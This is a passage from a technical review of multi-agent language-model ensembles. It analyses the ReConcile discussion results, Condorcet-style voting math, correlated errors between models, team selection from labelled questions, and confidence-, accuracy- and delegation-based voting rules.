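Chen and colleagues also report that the agents agreed on every question by round 3. The accuracies don't fit this, because if all three agents had given the same answers, they and the team would have the same accuracy. In round 3 the agents scored 77.0%, 76.7% and 77.0%, and the team scored 78.7%. The team's answer must have differed from ChatGPT's on at least 1.7% of questions, or about five answers over three runs of 100. Perhaps the agreement figure includes every question on which the agents had agreed in any round, while the accuracies come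 from agents that continued to answer and sometimes diverged again. Either way, the agents came close to full agreement, but the weighted vote still had to settle some differences.

Another comparison raises a question about the convincing samples. With samples but no discussion, the team scored 74.3%. With discussion but no samples, it scored 74.5%. Arranged by these two features, the StrategyQA results are:

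| | Vote in round 0 | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| With convincing samples | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| Without convincing samples | not reported | 74.5 |

A vote with samples takes at most a third of the calls that discussion without samples takes, but the two scores don't establish that it achieves as much. They differ in both features and come from separate runs on only 100 questions. Measuring what discussion adds by itself would require the score for a vote without samples, which is missing. That score was probably below the 74.3% for a vote with samples, because the samples already helped in round 0. They raised ChatGPT from 67.3% to 71.0% and Bard from 69.3% to 71.7%, and left Claude 2 unchanged, an average gain of 2.0 points. If the vote gained as much as the average agent, it would have scored about 72.3% without samples. Discussion would then have added about two points without samples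 and nearly five with them. That would fit the observation that agents without samples tended to stick to their first opinions, but with standard errors this large it is only a guess.

The round 0 vote also used only three calls per question, compared with up to nine for two rounds of discussion. Chen and colleagues don't report an equal-budget comparison, which would have taken three independent answers from each of the three models, with the same samples in the prompts, and combined all nine by the same weighted vote. Their 4.7-point gain therefore combines the effect of reading other agents' answers with the effect of up to six more calls. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) later reported an equal-budget test with small models, in which nine independent samples did at least as well as three agents in a three-round discussion.

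## Choosing models that do not fail together

Replacing three copies of ChatGPT with three different models raised ReConcile's score on StrategyQA by 6.8 points. Another mixed team might gain more, gain nothing or do worse than its best member. The result depends on how accurate the members are and how often they get the same questions wrong, both of which a user can measure before any discussion.

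### When a vote beats its members

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote can be more accurate than any individual voter when the voters' errors are independent. Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question, and each is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent if one agent's mistake doesn't make another agent's mistake on the same question any likelier, which separate prompts alone don't guarantee. With independent errors, all three agents are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, because any one of the three could be wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time, 8.4 percentage points more than any single agent.

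For three agents of accuracy p, the same sum gives the vote an accuracy of 3p² − 2p³. This is higher than p when p is between a half and 1, and lower when p is below a half. Three agents at 40%, for example, produce a vote that is right 35.2% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding more independent agents moves the vote's accuracy further from p in both cases. With agents at 70% each, five reach 83.7% and fifteen reach 95.0%, and the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number grows.

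Voting can work with less accurate agents when a question has more than two possible answers, because wrong votes can split. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the right answer can win even if each agent finds it less than half the time, as long as the wrong answers scatter. If each agent picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, the most common answer among enough such agents will almost always be right. This advantage disappears if the errors concentrate on one attractive option, as they could with option (c) of the keystroke question.

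### Members of unequal strength

A plain vote can also be less accurate than the best agent in it, even when the agents' errors are independent. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, again on yes/no questions. The weaker two change the result only when they both disagree with the strong one. They correct its mistake on 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of questions and wrongly overrule it on 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4%. The vote is right on 90 + 3.6 − 14.4 = 79.2% of questions, almost eleven points below the strong agent alone.

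The vote is as accurate as the strong agent alone, at 90%, when its two partners each have an accuracy q that satisfies 0.9(1 − q)² = 0.1q², which gives q = 75%. If the strong agent's accuracy is 80%, they each need about 67%. So the members don't have to be equally good, but two mediocre models can easily make the vote less accurate than a very good model alone.

### Correlation and the effective number of voters

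Real models do not make errors independently. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, the correlation r between two agents' scores measures how much their errors overlap. r is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. Two agents of accuracy p are both wrong with probability (1 − p)² + r·p(1 − p). At 70% accuracy, both are wrong on 9% of questions if r = 0 and 17.4% if r = 0.4.

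A vote works because the share of agents that are right varies less from question to question than a single agent does. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of this share for N agents as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r)

Independent agents would have a variance of p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of voters:

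N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Three models | Fifteen models | Limit for very many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 15.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.95 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.27 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.1 |

At r = 0.4, going from three models to fifteen adds the equivalent of only 0.6 independent models, and any number of models is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent ones.

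The formula doesn't fully determine how accurate a vote will be. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the accuracy of a three-way vote also depends on how often all three agents are right at once, which can vary even when the pairwise correlations are fixed. For example, three agents might each be right on 70% of questions, with r = 0.4 between each pair. If they fail only alone or all together, the majority is right on 82.6% of questions, which is better than with independent errors. If no agent ever fails alone, the majority is right on only 57.4%.

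Real teams probably fall between these extremes. Zhang models each question's difficulty as a draw from a beta distribution and assumes that agents err independently once the difficulty is fixed. Under these assumptions, a correlation of 0.4 gives this team a voting accuracy of 72.2%, reducing the gain from voting from 8.4 points to 2.2.

ReConcile's three agents seem to have made correlated errors in round 0 on StrategyQA. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on 81.0% of these yes/no questions, but the actual vote scored 74.3%. In Zhang's model, a correlation of about 0.4 would account for the difference, although ReConcile weighted its votes and the sample was small.

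### Why the error stops falling

Voting over repeated samples from a single model can raise accuracy only up to a limit. If a model is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is 70%. A vote over three samples is right on 73.6% of questions, and a vote over fifteen is right on 75.0%. More samples can't improve on this, because on the hard quarter they only make the vote more likely to be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* states that, in general, the accuracy of such a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

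Different models meet a similar limit if they find the same questions hard. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive it for true-or-false questions. They give model j a hidden score on each question,

Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

where U is a difficulty that all the models share, ξⱼ belongs to model j alone, and both are standard normal variables. The model errs if its score falls below a threshold, which they set to match its overall error rate ε. Statisticians call this construction a Gaussian copula.

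When there are very many models, their individual terms average out and only U matters. If U is so low that each model is more likely to fail than not, most of them fail and the vote is wrong. The chance of drawing such a question is

error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For models that err 30% of the time, the floor is 24% at ρ = 0.55 and 29% at ρ = 0.9. Turkmen and colleagues prove the limit for the best possible way of combining the answers, so under these assumptions no weighting of the votes can remove it.

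The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the models' hidden scores. It is larger than r, the correlation between whether one model is right or wrong and whether another is. At an error rate of 30%, ρ = 0.55 corresponds to an r of about 0.36, so putting a measured r into the floor formula gives too optimistic a result.

Turkmen and colleagues tested the assumptions on twelve language models and 4,183 medical exam questions from the MedMCQA benchmark, which they converted into true-or-false statements. The average ρ was 0.55, and errors simulated from the fitted statistical model reproduced how many language models failed at once. When the language models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the average ρ was 0.90. Nearly all of them were over 91% accurate on the reviews, and they mostly got the same few wrong.

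### How often different models make the same mistake

Models that get the same question wrong do less damage to a vote if their wrong answers differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often wrong answers coincide. They used the multiple-choice answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions both got wrong.

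When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair on HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

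Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate what makes a pair more alike. Having the same developer added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement rate on HELM and 6.6 on the Hugging Face data, where a shared architecture added another 7.6. Agreement also rose by 13.5 points on HELM and 5.0 on Hugging Face when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So two strong models from rival companies may share more wrong answers than two weak models from the same company.

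Faulty answer keys could partly explain why more accurate models share more errors. If the key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's recorded errors. Both leaderboards draw on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and other researchers have re-annotated part of it to fix mistakes.

Comparing strong models with weak ones raises another difficulty, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

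κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. If the models report probabilities for the options, CAPA uses these instead of only the top choice. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With accuracies p₁ and p₂ and k options, it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1). For two models at 70% on four-option questions, this is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they give the same answer on 76% of questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

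Unlike r, CAPA distinguishes a shared wrong answer from two different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity still rose with accuracy, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Their finding agrees with Kim and colleagues', but both studies used Hugging Face's leaderboard, so they are not entirely independent evidence.

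### Three tests of large teams

Kohli measured r directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs. The vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best model.

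The correct label in these tasks is the one most of 100 human annotators chose. On ambiguous pairs, the models' shared "errors" may just be a different reading. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 voters. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing models from different developers didn't help either. The three most correlated pairs of models were all from different companies, and a team of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 voters.

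A legal benchmark shows the same problem in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 305 four-option questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 90.5%, and the weakest model scored 57.7%. A vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

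The benchmark paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. The fifteen models averaged 74.6%. If their errors were independent, a vote among them would be right about 98% of the time, even though some models are much stronger than others. But unequal strength also matters. The vote beat all but the top four models, so it was a good deal better than a model chosen at random. A vote among only the top four or five would have been a fairer comparison with Gemini.

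Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answers but a vote can't recover them. This figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include the right answer on 98.7% of questions. They also found that the strongest models form a cluster that answers alike, but they measured raw agreement, which would be high among accurate models even if their errors were independent.

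For numerical answers, a team can average instead of voting. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) using Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. They collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen open models to 529 questions and measured errors in powers of ten. For each question, they split a model's error into a part shared by all its answers and a part that varied between answers, which is the only part averaging can remove.

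For a typical model, the error common to all its answers made up 90.6% of the variance, so thirty answers from one model were worth 1.10 independent answers and reduced the error by only 1.7%. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them were worth 1.65 independent answers. All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this shared bias explained only about a sixth of the common error. Removing the doubtful questions hardly changed the errors, so wrong values in the answer key were not the main cause either.

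Fortuna and Bertalanič then formed 4,928 five-member teams, each mixing two to five different models. A typical mixed team had 6.3% less error than the average of its members' same-model teams, but no mixed team was significantly better than five copies of the most accurate model. The models were small, had extended reasoning switched off and differed a lot in accuracy, so frontier models might benefit more from mixing.

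### Strength against diversity

Among the five-model teams in the Fermi study, a team's error followed its members' average accuracy almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98) and was almost unrelated to how correlated their errors were (−0.10). This doesn't show that correlated errors are unimportant, because accuracy will decide which team wins if the available models are all about equally correlated and some are far more accurate than others.

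Mixed teams that discuss their answers show a similar pattern. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared three discussion methods, using teams of three agents drawn from models with seven or eight billion parameters. LLM Debate is the method of Du and colleagues, Div-MAD makes two of the agents argue opposite sides, and DMAD gives each agent a different reasoning strategy. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

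| Questions and method | Worst same-model team | Mixed team | Best same-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, LLM Debate | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Text, Div-MAD | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Text, DMAD | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Images and text, LLM Debate | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Images and text, Div-MAD | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Images and text, DMAD | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

Only one mixed team beat the best same-model team, and another tied with it. The paper concludes that mixing models usually brings no improvement. But its table also shows that the mixed teams were much closer to the best same-model team than to the worst, and in three of the six rows they were within a point of the best. This suggests that a user who doesn't know which model suits a task would lose little by mixing, and could lose a great deal by picking the wrong model.

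The case for mixing models is weaker when one is clearly stronger than the others. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), several models each write a response and another model merges them into one. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) kept this procedure but replaced the six different models with six samples from the strongest. It compared the two approaches on AlpacaEval 2.0, which scores responses by how often GPT-4 prefers them to reference responses. The strongest model alone scored 53.1% and the other five between 25.4% and 43.9%. The mixed team scored 59.1%, and six samples of the strongest model scored 65.7%. The mixed team needed an extra layer of merging to reach 65.1%.

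Li and colleagues also varied the members and the temperature to make about 70 teams for each of three other benchmarks. They estimated how much the members' average accuracy and the diversity of their responses each improved the merged answer. Both helped on every benchmark, but accuracy helped more. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy added 2.6, 4.5 and 4.7 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in diversity added 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8.

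Diversity can still help if the models are similarly strong. In one test that began by merging thirty samples from one model, adding responses from a second model of similar accuracy raised the score by about two points. Adding responses from a model that was five points weaker lowered it by more than one and a half points. But in another test with the same two similar models, a team of three samples from each scored 70.7%, between the 69.0% and 71.3% scored by the two single-model teams. A merging model can leave out a bad response, while a plain vote counts every response, so weak models might do even more harm in a vote.

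### Choosing a team from a small labelled set

This suggests that users should test candidate models on the kind of question they plan to ask. Public leaderboards show which models are strong in general, and knowing who developed each model does little to predict which ones fail together. About 200 questions with known answers are enough to start, since Kohli found that the estimated number of effective voters stabilized at around that many.

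The first step is to ask every candidate every question and save the answers. Their accuracies show which models to drop. A score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a candidate three points behind the leader may be just as good, but one fifteen points behind is almost certainly worse. The break-even rule gives a rough minimum accuracy for the remaining candidates, and correlated errors raise it.

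The next step is to measure r for each pair:

r = (share both got right − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose model A is right on 160 of the 200 questions, model B on 150, and both on 135. The shares are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.675, so r = (0.675 − 0.6)/0.173 = 0.43. With three or more options, it also helps to count how often the two models give the same wrong answer.

These numbers help explain why a team does well or badly, but a program can also test every possible team directly by computing its vote from the saved answers, without calling any model again. Ten candidates make 120 teams of three, and the best team should at least beat the best single model. Some of its lead will be luck, because it was picked as the best of 120, so the user should set aside some labelled questions and score the chosen team on those.

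With many candidates, a user can build the team one model at a time. Turkmen and colleagues start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct label, given the answers of the models already chosen. On the medical questions, this method picked two OpenAI models and then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. Choosing by accuracy alone filled the first four places with OpenAI models. A third method penalised similarity without accounting for which errors the models shared, and it soon added models that were only 66% accurate.

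The differences in error rate were small. With five models, the method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for the best single model, GPT-5-chat. On MMLU, the best team had an error rate of 14.1%, and the best single model about 15.0%. The method also estimated the relationships between models from thousands of labelled statements.

A set of 200 questions can't detect such small differences. If two teams give different results on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.2 points, and confirming a lead of 0.7 points would take roughly 8,000 questions. A small set can still rule out weak models and near-duplicates. If several of the remaining teams score about the same, the user can choose the cheapest. If none of them beats the best single model on the held-out questions, that model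 is the better choice.

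## Combining the first answers by vote

Once a team's members have answered independently, a program must combine their answers. Most rules are weighted votes like ReConcile's, and they differ in how they set wᵢ, the weight of the i-th answer. In a plurality vote, every weight is 1. Other rules base the weights on the models' confidence or past accuracy, and a few replace the weighted sum with something more elaborate. None of these rules needs answers from after round 0, so a discussion is worth its extra model calls only if it beats the best of these rules.

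### How much plain voting still adds

Plain voting produced large gains when Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives their figures for PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time. A vote over forty samples scored 74.4% on GSM8K, compared with 56.5% for a single chain of thought.

Recent models have much less to gain from voting on such questions. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 99.2% with three samples and 99.6% with fifteen. Fifteen samples removed most of the remaining errors, but this was a gain of at most eight problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4 points from twenty samples on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On MATH-500 it improved up to about ten samples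 and got slightly worse beyond fifteen.

Loo attributes the decline to stray wrong answers among the extra samples, but a few of these can't change a majority vote when most samples are right. Instead of counting votes, Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer, and that model may have made the mistakes. The Flash-Lite test also had only 250 questions, so the decline may be due to chance.

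Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two groups of four open models, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. Two models are in both groups because users can switch their reasoning off. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples beat a single sample by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models made only about a third as many errors with a single sample, so the vote removed the same share of errors in both groups, 25%. On four other benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'.

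For the two models that appear in both groups, turning reasoning on made wrong answers more alike. The probability that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, from 30% to 49% for the larger model on MATH-500. This makes a wrong answer more likely to win the vote on hard problems. But reasoning also made hard problems rarer, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel out.

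More samples can also lower accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect in small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Althoubi reports that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another. These figures count questions regardless of how much accuracy fell, so many of the losses could be small, such as a fall from 5% to 0%.

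Some newer rules aim to reach the same accuracy with fewer samples. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to answers that reappear when the model regenerates its reasoning. With five reasoning models, this method matched the accuracy at which plain voting stops improving, using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

### Weights from confidence

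A vote can also give more weight to answers in which a model is more confident. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, turn each sample's confidence cᵢ into a weight with the softmax function:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

If T is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the rule is effectively a plurality vote. As T approaches 0, all the weight goes to the most confident sample, no matter how many votes the other answers have. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T on a tenth of their questions.

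They tested four measures of confidence on nine open models and four benchmarks. For the first, the model rates its finished answer as 0 or 1, and for the second, it rates the answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The third is the average probability of the tokens in the response. The fourth, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the token "1" when asked to rate its answer as 0 or 1.

| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Right answer rated above a wrong one | Plain samples needed to match ten weighted ones |
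|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

All four measures improved slightly on plurality voting. With ten samples, P(True) raised accuracy by 1.1% in relative terms, and the 0-to-100 rating raised it by 0.4%. The main benefit was that they needed fewer samples.

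The best-calibrated measure helped least. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model is right on 95% of its attempts at easy questions and 5% of its attempts at hard ones, and always states the matching figure as its confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for voting because all the answers to any one question get the same weight. To help a vote, confidence must distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The third column of the table shows how well each of the four measures does this, and their ranking there matches their order of usefulness.

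### Why stated confidence is a weak weight

ReConcile and many other systems have to rely on stated confidence because token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models. Stated confidence often clustered near the top of the scale, especially in models trained to follow instructions. On individual questions, its average correlation with the probability the model assigned to its answer was only 0.135. Adding praise, criticism or even irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence without making it more informative.

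When stated confidences cluster like this, weighting votes by them rarely overturns a majority. ReConcile's recalibration table spreads the values out, but it can't separate answers given with the same stated confidence.

Confidence-weighted voting scored higher than plurality voting in a small test by Zhang and colleagues, which they call illustrative. They took sixteen samples per question from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks. Plurality voting scored 73.1%. Weighting each vote 3, 2 or 1, depending on whether the model called itself very confident, moderately confident or uncertain, scored 75.3%. Weighting by a numeric confidence score from 0 to 10 scored 78.3%. The finer scale produced more varied weights, which fits their explanation. However, the three versions used different prompts, so some of the gain could come from better answers rather than from the weighting. Comparing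 the accuracy of single samples under each prompt would settle this.

Coarse scores had the opposite effect in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). One version of their seven-billion-parameter model was trained to state its confidence accurately, but weighting its votes by that confidence lowered average accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5%. Its scores bunched at the bottom of the scale, with a median of 0.01 and a smaller cluster around 0.5, so one sample at 0.5 could outvote 49 samples at 0.01. In another version, a small network estimated confidence from the model's internal state. These scores were spread much more evenly, and weighting votes by them raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%.

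The largest negative result comes from Althoubi, who tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark. None beat plurality voting by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. But the benchmarks had between 83 and 500 questions each, too few to detect the gains of about one percent that Taubenfeld and colleagues found using thousands of questions. So the two studies are compatible, and both suggest that confidence weighting adds very little on average.

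All of these tests weighted samples from a single model. If that model is equally overconfident in all its samples, the vote is unaffected. In a mixed vote, however, one model may be right 95% of the time when it states a confidence of 0.9, and another only 60% of the time, so the overconfident model gets too much weight on every question. ReConcile doesn't correct this imbalance, because it uses the same table to convert confidence into weight for all its agents.

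### Weights from past accuracy

A user with some labelled questions can measure each model's accuracy and ignore what it states. If agent i is right with probability θᵢ, each question has K possible answers, and errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, the best weight is

wᵢ = ln( (K − 1) · θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ) )

For yes/no questions, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the optimal way to combine independent votes is to weight each agent by the logarithm of the odds that it is right. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six 60% agents to outvote one 90% agent. An agent that does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it gives.

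Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, tested a version of this rule on yes/no questions with three small models. It scored 75.1%, compared with 73.4% for plurality, and about 25 labelled questions were enough to estimate the weights. The models' reliabilities were about 74%, 68% and 68%, which the formula turns into weights of 1.05, 0.75 and 0.75. If each model cast one vote, these weights would always give the same result as plurality, because the best model can't outvote the other two. The gain must come from other features of the method. It can exaggerate the differences between models, and it counts the challenges and concessions they make in a discussion.

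Without labelled questions, a user can estimate reliability from agreement alone. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. Its simplest version works like this:

1. Take the plurality answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each agent's reliability as the share of questions on which it gives the provisional answer.
3. Recompute the probability of each answer to each question, using these reliabilities as weights.
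4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

The method assumes that agents err independently, so it overestimates the reliability of agents that share errors. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are each right on 75% of yes/no questions. A and B agree on 90% of the questions, while C agrees with each of them on 70%. If their errors were independent, the only reliabilities above one half that fit these agreement rates would be 95% for A and B and 72% for C. In a larger team, such inflated estimates could let a few near-identical agents outvote all the others.

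Agreement also can't distinguish a team that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong. On yes/no questions, the model fits the data equally well if every θᵢ is replaced with 1 − θᵢ and the answers are swapped. In Stan and Napoletano's test, the Dawid-Skene estimate scored 65.9%, 7.5 points below plurality. Since 25 labels are enough to do better, there is little reason to rely on agreement alone.

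### Five answers and three winners

The keystroke question from the first section shows how much the voting rule can matter. Its correct answer is (b), and the five models and their figures are hypothetical. The confidence weights use the softmax formula with T = 0.1, and the accuracy weights use the logarithmic formula with K = 5.

| Model | Answer | Stated confidence | Past accuracy | Confidence weight | Accuracy weight |
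|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (c) | 0.8 | 50% | 0.076 | 1.39 |
| B | (c) | 0.8 | 50% | 0.076 | 1.39 |
| C | (c) | 0.8 | 40% | 0.076 | 0.98 |
| D | (a) | 1.0 | 60% | 0.564 | 1.79 |
| E | (b) | 0.9 | 95% | 0.207 | 4.33 |

Adding up the weights for each answer gives three different winners:

| Rule | (a) | (b) | (c) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 1 | 3 | (c) |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.207 | 0.229 | (a) |
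| Past accuracy | 1.79 | 4.33 | 3.75 | (b) |

Only the last rule gets the right answer, but a small change in E's past accuracy would reverse the result. At 90%, E's weight would be 3.58 and (c) would win. An accuracy of 95% measured on 25 questions has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so a five-point difference could easily arise by chance. The confidence vote is also sensitive to T. At any T above about 0.18, the three votes for (c) outweigh D's certainty.

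### Delegation

Under delegation, an uncertain voter passes part of its vote to others. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, took 128 samples per question from a small Qwen3 model and divided them into sixteen groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer and keeps a share

αⱼ = 1 − Hⱼ

of its vote for that answer. Hⱼ measures how divided the group is, from 0 if all eight samples agree to about 1 if they are evenly spread. The rest of the vote goes to groups with similar reasoning. Group i receives

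(1 − αⱼ) · max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₗ max(sₗⱼ, 0)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the texts of groups i and j. The receiving groups keep or pass on these votes by the same rule until every vote rests on an answer. On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six the right one, and delegation reversed the result because the minority's reasoning was more coherent.

On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, delegation scored 42.2% and a majority vote among the sixteen groups scored 40.7%. The difference is only 181 questions, and the comparison counts every tied majority vote as wrong. With sixteen voters, ties are common enough on hard questions that breaking them at random might close much of the gap. A simple vote count over all 128 samples would also have been a better baseline.

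The rule uses agreement within a group as its measure of confidence, but agreement only partly predicts whether the majority is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.6. P(True), an alternative measure, may be worse for small models. Although it was the best measure in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, Sakai and colleagues found it slightly worse than chance at separating their model's right answers from its wrong ones.

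### Letting a model read all the answers

The rules so far mostly ignore what the responses contain. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a small model to read the responses and choose one. Its inputs include how similar each response is to the others, another language model's rating of the reasoning, and each model's stated confidence and past accuracy. Choosing among responses from three open models, it beat the best of them by 4.6 points and a majority vote by 8.1. The majority vote was therefore 3.5 points worse than the best model, and a user could have gained those points just by picking that model. The remaining 4.6 points required about 3,200 labelled questions for training and validation, far more than the 25 that were enough for accuracy weights.

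A general language model can do the same job with a prompt instead of training, and it can write a new answer as well as select one. This doesn't reliably beat counting votes. In Stan and Napoletano's test, Mixture-of-Agents scored 71.8%, below plurality voting's 73.4%, even though the model that merged the answers was stronger than any of the models that voted.

*Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the model that writes the final answer a record of each participant's past performance. Several models answer practice questions, and a committee of language models grades their answers from −100 to 100 and states how uncertain each grade is. The average grades form a table of each model's score on each kind of task. When a new question arrives, the models answer it independently, and one model receives all their responses and the table in its prompt and writes the final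 answer, without using the scores in a numerical vote.

They tested nine models on science questions and on writing research proposals. Gains are relative to the average single model:

| Method | Gain, questions | Tokens | Gain, proposals | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.0% | 4,830 | 2.4% | 6,260 |
| Weighted vote | 3.7% | 4,830 | 2.8% | 6,260 |
| Roundtable Policy | 13.0% | 5,360 | 11.0% | 6,950 |
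| Discussion | 11.0% | 14,510 | 5.1% | 18,880 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 13.4% | 15,310 | 9.3% | 19,750 |

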